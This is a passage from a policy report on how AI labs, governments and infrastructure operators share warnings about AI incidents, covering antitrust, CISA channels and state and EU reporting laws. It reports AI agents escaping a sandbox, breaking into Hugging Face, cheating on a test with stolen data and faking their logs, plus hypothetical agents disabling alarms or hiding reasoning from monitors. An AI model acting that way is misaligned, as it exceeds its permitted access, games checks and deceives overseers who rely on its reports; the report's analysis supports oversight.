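The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security. Individual companies have several reasons to keep quiet:

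- **Reputation.** A lab that tells a competitor about an escaped agent is giving that competitor something to mention to customers.
- **Lawsuits.** If a lab writes to a company that its agent has been inside the company's servers, it has more or less written the first page of the complaint.
- **Trade secrets.** The transcript of an agent's run can reveal how the lab builds its tools and tests its models. It may also contain customers' data.
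- **Teaching attackers.** A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards may help other people do it, and published indicators tell hackers which of their accounts and machines investigators have found.

The Frontier Model Forum says that a company may share less in a voluntary exchange if sharing more could trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator.

These reasons better justify leaving details out of a warning than not sending one. Anthropic could have told the 30 targets which addresses to block without explaining how the hackers had manipulated Claude. A lab can likewise tell a water utility to disable an account without handing over the transcript. The exception is the fear of lawsuits, because the victim most needs to know that the agent was there, which is also what the lab's lawyers would least like to put in writing. A contract or law could reduce that fear by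 keeping the warning out of court while still letting the victim sue over the damage.

### Antitrust law

Warnings between labs also raise an antitrust concern because the labs compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

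A company doesn't restrain trade by calling another to report that an account is attacking people. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said the law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added statutory protection. A warning that lists addresses and stolen credentials looks much like the information the agencies had in mind, even if an AI agent left those traces.

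The legal risk increases when companies decide together what to do about a warning. A lab that finds a weakness its competitors' models share can tell them about it fairly safely. But if they all then agree to hold back new models until they have fixed it, a court might treat that agreement to limit what they sell as illegal outright.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages even the safer exchanges. A researcher who wants to call a counterpart at another lab may need a lawyer's approval, and a busy one may not bother to ask. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered some reassurance. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Chris Meserole,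 the Forum's executive director, told Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed countering it at all.

Distillation is a harder antitrust case than a warning, because countering it might require labs to jointly refuse customers or limit releases. Much of the other evidence consists of off-the-record remarks by lab employees, who may find it easier to blame antitrust law than rivalry. The article recommends an exemption that its authors disclose they helped develop.

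Antitrust law doesn't seem to explain the delays of summer 2026. OpenAI's staff misjudged the June 27 alert inside their own company, and Hugging Face didn't know whom to call. After Anthropic called Irregular, three competing labs apparently heard the news within days, though no antitrust exemption was in place.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Labs' lawyers became more nervous, with good reason, on September 18, 2026, when four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

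*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) traces the alleged agreement mainly to September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. Amodei had written that the government should at least make such talks possible, but two days after the essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

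The plaintiffs have no internal documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they rely on public statements and press reports. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky, and they seek triple damages and a court order. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to labs asking the government for regulation.

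These allegations are about the pace of development, so a warning about a dangerous agent would be a very different case. The suit could still discourage warnings indirectly, because a cautious lab would normally ask the Justice Department before joining a new channel with its competitors, and its lawyers now know that plaintiffs may use that request against it.

### For and against an exemption

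Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would create two exemptions. Companies could exchange information or help about serious AI security risks without notifying anyone first. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they gave the Justice Department written notice beforehand. (Senator Adam Schiff's office's one-page summary of the bill (2026) mentions notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits.)

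The covered risks include a serious loss of control over critical infrastructure and an AI system that evades the people responsible for monitoring it or shutting it down. A lab could therefore phone a competitor about an escaped agent at any hour, without paperwork. If sued, the lab would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it, which could burden a startup.

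Supporters include Google and the health sector's ISAC, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The ISAC argued that removing antitrust barriers would also protect the critical infrastructure that depends on AI companies. Just Security says new guidance from the agencies would not be enough, because it can't stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. The subscribers' suit, filed the following month, is the kind of private claim that guidance can't stop.

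Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that companies would use safety as cover for limiting competition. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected the public. That expert preferred guidance partly because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

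The Washington Monthly presented the labs' request as a ruse when it published Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

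Most of this criticism is about coordinated slowdowns. The Chamber asked its experts about companies "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities", and a warning does neither. Congress could protect warnings and avoid the main objection by passing the bill's exemption for exchanging information without its exemption for delays. The benefit would probably be modest, because the exemption wouldn't require anyone to give a warning. Antitrust law also matters much less when a lab warns a water utility, since the two don't compete.

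AIP's bill tracker (2026) lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in negotiations, but Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

### Who is left outside

The Frontier Model Forum includes most of the largest American labs, but not SpaceXAI or any startup. The Forum plans to try sharing information with nonmembers, beginning with other developers of advanced models. That would leave out a small software company that turns a lab's model into a maintenance assistant for a water utility, even though that company may be the only one that knows which tools the assistant can use.

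Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computers as well as building AI, already belong to the group that shares warnings. It isn't clear whether a warning sent to their AI safety researchers would reach the staff who can suspend a customer's machine. Smaller cloud hosts are not in the group, including Modal, where OpenAI's agents found their base for attacking Hugging Face.

Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot switch off copies that other people are running. Meta, a Forum member, has released such models. A maker can publish advice and a corrected version, but to reach the people with copies, it would need help from platforms such as Hugging Face, which could put a notice on the download page. SAFE might suit these makers better, since its drafters want the same process for open and closed models and include Hugging Face, which runs the largest download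 site.

Chinese labs are outside the Forum, and some of the sharing between American labs is directed against them. The Senate bill would protect cooperation to counter theft and distillation by Chinese companies. That is understandable, but people all over the world run Chinese open-weight models, and Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in at the company. If an American lab found that agents built on such a model were attacking power companies, the model's maker might know best how to recognize them. But the lab would have to find a contact there itself, as Vanhoef had to write to Wi-Fi manufacturers one by one before a CERT took over.

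## The US government's channels between AI companies and essential services

Labs and infrastructure operators rarely deal with each other, but federal agencies deal with both, so a lab could ask the government to pass on a warning. Since January 2025 the government has published a procedure for voluntary reports, planned an information center for AI, opened a clearinghouse for software flaws and formed a White House task force. Most of this work is about getting information to the government, and officials have given much less attention to sending urgent warnings to operators such as water utilities.

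### A voluntary report to CISA

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies, which had run two practice exercises on AI incidents in 2024.

Suppose a lab finds that an intruder has been feeding instructions to the water utility's maintenance assistant. The lab can use the playbook's checklist to report what happened, which AI system it affected, how the lab noticed and what traces the intruder left. The lab adds a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who may see the report. CISA's analysts then check the information, compare it with what they already have and work out who else may be at risk. They can send the useful parts to other companies and agencies, publish an advisory or plan a response with several partners. They can also contact the organizations they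 think the intruder has reached.

Each step is voluntary, so the lab chooses whether to report, CISA decides what to do with the report, and the utility may ignore what it receives. The playbook sets no deadline for CISA to warn a victim.

The playbook covers cybersecurity incidents, in which something threatens a computer system or its data without lawful authority. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly fits that description. OpenAI's on-call staff would have been less likely to think of the playbook on June 27, when they let the hacking test continue.

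CISA also has fewer people to handle reports than it used to. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand the threat from AI. Daniel now runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. In October he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA had sent fewer alerts over the past year, and blamed cuts in staff and money.

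### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would lead it, and it would serve every sector that runs essential services. The plan also directed agencies to prioritize sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with companies, and encouraged CISA to cover AI in its incident response playbooks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

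The center still did not exist six months later. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official under the director, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A draft memo on how to set up the center was circulating among the agencies. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan.

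The government's case for the center is that it would quickly alert businesses and infrastructure operators to new threats, such as self-directed malware and weaknesses in AI models. Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group" later, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Industry has more or less started on such a group with the SAFE proposal of August.

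IT-ISAC's argument for using the existing centers instead is strongest for the organizations receiving a warning, because a utility will take a call from the E-ISAC more seriously than one from a new center. The argument is weaker for the organization sending the warning, because a lab whose agent has gotten into a bank, a hospital and a water system would have to find the right contact at several ISACs, and might not yet know which sectors the agent had reached.

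A small AI-ISAC could give labs one number to call without replacing any existing organization. Its staff would call the sector centers, which would call their members. Each handover adds some delay, and CERT experiments suggest that messages get lost in handovers, so the staff would need to follow up until each sector center confirmed that it had the warning.

### One clearinghouse with several names

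On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Security Agency, CISA and the White House's national cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

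The White House announced the result on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. Press reports used different names for it, which can make one program look like several. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, called it a coordination group but noted that it fulfilled the June order. Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN story, used the order's own term, "clearinghouse." The program's actual name is Gold Eagle, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

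Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, including the many that AI models now find. Under the order, its jobs are to:

- keep organizations that scan for flaws from duplicating each other's work
- find flaws and confirm that they are real
- decide which ones to fix first, and help get the fixes to the people who need them.

The list doesn't include misbehavior by an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI could have sent Gold Eagle the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's Artifactory, but the program had no obvious place to report the more urgent news that the agents were using those flaws to escape.

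Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, SC Media reports, and at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The June order told the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives through CISA, but these apply to civilian federal agencies, not utilities.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, though they expected the clearinghouse to give some help with deciding which flaws to fix first. The PHP flaws of October were well suited to the clearinghouse, but three months after its launch, PHP's developers still needed OpenAI and Wiz to contact large cloud hosts for them.

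The order also asks CISA to make it easier for local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. This access could help with warnings, but only if the labs also relaxed the filters that hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the White House task force, which is separate from Gold Eagle, on October 4, 2026. It is called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

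The task force got its first case within a week. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications its model had filed, one in May and 19 in August. The warning arrived about five months after the first application and at least five weeks after the last. Because the State Department was both a government body and the affected party, one message served as both a warning and an incident report.

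On October 9 the task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which cites Axios. The statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement. A lab might still comply because displeasing the White House can hurt it in other ways, but a task force statement is much weaker than a statute.

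A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Michael to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It also set up three subcommittees, on working with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. Stan's (2026) headline, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, gives the time limit, which would end around mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

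The task force met again on November 12. Members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about the legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but adopted no measures at the meeting.

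In both plans the information goes to federal officials. If a lab reports an escaped agent and a power company reports a strange login, an official might connect the two. But the task force has not published a procedure for what happens next, including who calls the power company and how soon. The subcommittee on infrastructure would be the natural group to write one.

CISA would normally make that call, but it isn't among the members Trump named. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, described the agency as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Experts quoted a month later in Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*, expected the group to have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. Clayton can draw on intelligence that CISA may not have. But many people who run pumps and substations have no security clearance,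 so someone has to turn secret intelligence into plain instructions they can use. CISA has practice at that and already knows many of the operators.

### Government advice on agents that act without instructions

In October 2026, CISA joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in publishing the most relevant federal document so far, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It is about AI behavior rather than software flaws, and covers what it calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set.

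OpenAI's agents met that definition by June 27 at the latest, when staff saw them using a server to get into the rest of the research network. A company following the practices would have had a plan for shutting the agents down. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, so warning the victim doesn't depend on reporting to an agency.

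The definition excludes agents that an outsider has hijacked, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The 2025 playbook covers hijacked agents, so in principle the two documents together address most of the problems an agent could cause. But a lab often can't tell at first whether an agent has been hijacked or is misbehaving on its own, and staff could lose the first hour deciding which document applies.

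| Channel | Who sends | Who receives | What it carries | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2025 playbook | AI companies and their partners | CISA, which can pass it on | Attacks on AI systems, and flaws in them | No |
| AI-ISAC | Not settled | Businesses and infrastructure operators | AI-related threats and weaknesses in models | Not open |
| Gold Eagle | Government and industry | Software makers and infrastructure operators | Software flaws and fixes | No |
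| Super Intelligence Force | Labs, and perhaps infrastructure operators later | Federal officials | Breaches, hacks and other AI incidents | Labs must report, with no stated penalty |
| October 2026 practices | Companies training or testing agents | Affected parties, the government and the public | Actions nobody instructed the agent to take | No |

### The forum that closed in 2025

Infrastructure companies could once discuss such matters regularly with the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, set up in 2006. The council was exempt from the public notice and open meetings that federal law normally requires of advisory committees, so a power company could discuss its weak points with officials in private. The Department of Homeland Security shut the council down in March 2025.

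The department plans to replace the old council with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR. ANCHOR was still in preparation in early 2026, and it's unclear how much of the council's work it has taken over. The task force's infrastructure subcommittee may do some of the same work for AI, but it's also unclear whether companies can speak as freely there.

A lab and a group of utilities could use a forum of this kind to agree in advance on whom to call and what a warning should contain, though the forum wouldn't deliver a warning at night. The people involved would also have met, which makes a later phone call easier to believe.

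### Legal cover that keeps expiring

The main legal protection for companies that exchange warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" (roughly, technical information that describes an attack or a weakness) and defensive measures with one another or with the government, for cybersecurity purposes. A company that follows the rules gets several kinds of protection:

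- Nobody can sue it for having shared the information.
- The exchange doesn't violate antitrust law.
- The public can't obtain what it gave the government through a freedom of information request.
- Regulators generally can't use that information to penalize its lawful activities.

In return, the company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

The Act protects a company from being sued for sharing a warning, but not for the incident the warning describes. If a lab tells a utility that the lab's AI agent has been inside the utility's network, the utility can't sue over the message, but it can still sue over the break-in, and nothing in the Act clearly stops it from using the message as evidence. The Act also doesn't require anyone to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one. A company could get an accurate warning about another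 company and do nothing without violating the Act.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Lawmakers revived it that November in the bill that ended the shutdown. It lapsed a second time, briefly, in early 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The most recent extension, in a short-term spending bill in September 2026, runs to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), so the Act was still in force in early December.

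A longer renewal has support in both parties but has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants it tied to limits on government pressure over online speech. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to adopt the House version. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but that is too late for the December deadline.

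It's hard to show that the lapses have stopped any warnings. Daniel told Roll Call that established sharing had not changed much, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Labs are mostly new to this kind of sharing, so they are the companies most likely to be discouraged. The lapses don't explain the delays of July 2026, because the Act was in force then.

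The task force's plans may not fit the Act well. A company reporting to the government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to get the Act's full protection. The president can designate another agency to receive reports as well, but not the Defense Department. Michael, who is designing the new process for labs, works at the Pentagon. If that process sends reports straight there, labs could lose protection they would have had by reporting to CISA. The simplest solution is for CISA to receive the reports and forward them.

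The task force has also urged agencies to be more lenient with AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. If that is correct, labs might worry less about regulators, but they could still face private lawsuits.

### Is a misbehaving model a "cyber threat"?

The Act protects a warning only if its contents count as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. Congress wrote these definitions in 2015 with human hackers in mind, but they mostly describe what happened rather than who did it.

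Under the Act, a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. Indicators of a threat include signs of probing, ways to get around a security control, weaknesses in software and the harm an incident has caused. Although some of these categories use the word "malicious", probing by an AI model can count even with no human attacker behind it. The Act defines "malicious reconnaissance" as probing for weaknesses in connection with a known or suspected threat, so nobody has to prove bad intent.

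The agents that broke into Hugging Face would therefore very probably count, and OpenAI could have shared their addresses and methods under the Act. An outsider's hijacking of the utility's maintenance assistant would very probably count too.

The assistant that turns off alarms to shorten its list of tickets is a harder case. If the utility gave it permission to change alarm settings, a lawyer could argue that it did nothing unauthorized. Another lawyer could reply that the utility never authorized it to change them for that purpose. I doubt they could settle this quickly.

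Some warnings probably fall outside the Act. If a lab discovers that its model hides its reasoning when it detects a monitor, the lab has good reason to warn other companies that run the model, but no computer system has been attacked. The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, so a report that a customer had prompted a chatbot to ignore its rules might lack protection.

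Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add to them. Daniel gave Roll Call the example of distillation. An addition covering AI systems that act outside their operators' limits would improve warnings more than one covering distillation, and Congress could borrow a definition from the October practices. Daniel suggests first renewing the Act unchanged for a few years to allow time for drafting.

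Until then, a lab can keep a warning covered by the Act by limiting it to technical facts. "Block these four addresses and disable this account" is very likely an indicator or a defensive measure. A 300-page transcript of the agent's run may be neither, and it could also contain customers' personal information.

### An AI threat fusion center

A more ambitious idea is an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers are offices where staff from different agencies combine what they know. States and large cities set up about 80 of them after the September 11 attacks to connect local police with federal intelligence. An AI version would bring together people from labs, cloud hosts, CISA, the intelligence agencies and the sector ISACs. They could compare unusual requests seen by a lab with unusual traffic seen by a cloud host and an unusual login at a utility, which no single company can do.

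Such a center would have been most useful in the week after the Hugging Face break-in, when it could have asked all the labs whether they recognized a particular server name or storage account. If Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server, asking the labs about it might have ended the search in a day. The labs would only have needed to answer the question, without handing over any records in advance.

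A fusion center would have done little about the earlier failures, because it can't pass on a signal that a company has dismissed, and OpenAI's staff dismissed one on June 27. A rule inside the lab, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute limit, is a better remedy for dismissed signals.

Reaching small operators would also remain difficult. Anthropic couldn't reach one of the three organizations its model had broken into, and a new federal center wouldn't automatically have better contact details. It would have to get them from ISACs and cloud hosts. The center also wouldn't have power over anyone's machines unless Congress granted it.

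The existing fusion centers are not an encouraging model for urgent work. In 2012 a Senate investigation found that the intelligence they sent to Washington was often poor and "rarely timely", and that the Department of Homeland Security never published nearly a third of the draft reports investigators reviewed. The department disputed the findings. But those centers had a vague job, which tends to lead people to write reports. A center for AI would do better with a narrow job, such as identifying who owns an attacking agent and contacting both the owner and the victims.

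CISA could try this in its existing buildings. It would need staff on duty at all hours, a current emergency contact at every large lab and cloud host, and a promise from each to answer the question "Is this yours?" within an hour.

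## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

Most of the US government's channels for AI warnings are voluntary, but several states and the European Union require labs to report serious incidents. California's requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, less than seven months before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The state office that receives the reports said the break-in fell below the threshold for reporting.

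A report to an authority protects a power company only if the authority warns the company in time, and none of the four main laws requires the authority to do so.

### Who must report, and how fast

The state entries in the table below come from the laws themselves, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The EU's AI Act requires labs only to report "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds specific deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused.

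| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
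| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to any suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
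| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Passing it on | Optional: legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Optional: other government bodies | Optional: same list as California | Optional: foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

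New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports.

The two newer state laws give labs 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than California allows, and the period also starts sooner. It begins when a lab learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody there has concluded that one has. That would matter in a case like OpenAI's on June 27, when on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

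A report can be very short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description. Through their reporting systems, they also ask whether the lab was using the model internally. None asks who else may be in danger, which is the first thing an official would need to know to warn anyone.

The laws also cover only companies that train the largest models. Irregular, the testing company that knew about break-ins by several labs' models in July, has no duty under them if it doesn't train such a model itself. The same is true of a cloud host or the software company that turns a lab's model into a maintenance assistant.

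### Did the July break-in count?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. The Hugging Face break-in clearly does not fit three of them.

| Part of the definition | What happened in July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results | No known access to weights, and no injuries | No |
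| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the listed causes, but with far too little damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody came to harm | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | See below | Arguable |

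Soon after OpenAI's announcement, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth part in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had gotten around their restrictions and used stolen information to pass a test, but they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. On August 26, the reviewers from METR and Redwood Research reported evidence of hiding: attempts to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarizes the finding as agents faking parts of their own activity logs. Deception is therefore much easier to argue now than it was in July.

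The exception for tests is more disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the clause more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The exception applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

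The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law is concerned with. However, the law's list of routes to catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both to cheat on a test. The law provides no way to measure whether an increase in risk is "material", so a lab's lawyers could argue either that the break-in met the requirement or that it didn't.

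At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their accounts 16 days later, so the office had reached its view before the evidence of log tampering was public. A spokesperson later told the site that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. That's generally true, but it doesn't answer the question about deception.

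Mission Local adds that the law did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German wiki either. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack.

The outcome might well have been different under the EU's rules. The code of practice gives a lab five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and mentions cyberattacks specifically. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on July 25. But a lawyer could object that the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, and doesn't mention cyberattacks as such.

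The government might not have learned of the break-in itself much sooner under a reporting duty. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the article gives no dates. OpenAI told the public on July 21. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident from July 20, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 and California's on August 4.

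An earlier report could have been more useful. If the events of June 27 had been reportable, California's deadline would have been July 12, the day after the first breach of Hugging Face. New York's deadline, if its law had been in force, would have been June 30, 11 days before the breach. A report on June 30 could not have named Hugging Face, because nobody knew where the agents would go, but an official who read it might have asked OpenAI why the test was still running.

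### High and low thresholds

California's lawmakers deliberately set a high threshold for reporting. One of the 2025 amendments to SB 53 limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had proposed a broader safety law the year before, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the OpenAI incident. He has an interest in that claim being true, because he wrote both bills and is running for Congress.

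There are reasonable arguments for keeping the threshold high:

- **Cost.** Somebody has to investigate each event, decide whether it qualifies and clear the report with lawyers. A large lab has staff for this, and a startup may not.
- **Noise.** In September, labs and researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of questionable behavior. A state office that received a report on each would struggle to find the few that mattered.
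- **Weaker incentive to look.** Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records voluntarily. A lab that must report everything it finds, and may face a fine or a lawsuit as a result, has a reason to search less thoroughly.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, objected on cost grounds, saying that the new teams, technology and review committees could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The objection is much stronger against continuous monitoring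 than against a reporting duty, because a lab can write a date and a short description in an afternoon.

Arnold and Llerena argue for a lower reporting threshold. Officials would learn little from a law limited to disasters, because they would hear about 50 deaths without a special report. Arnold and Llerena also point out that it often takes an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. A law shouldn't require a lab to know this before reporting, since the report is supposed to bring the facts to light.

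They would have labs report theft of a model and loss of control, even when no harm follows, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities or a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest regular reports that combine and anonymize many events, and a simple notice during an emergency with the details to follow. They also suggest minimum requirements for testing, so that a lab can't avoid reports by testing less.

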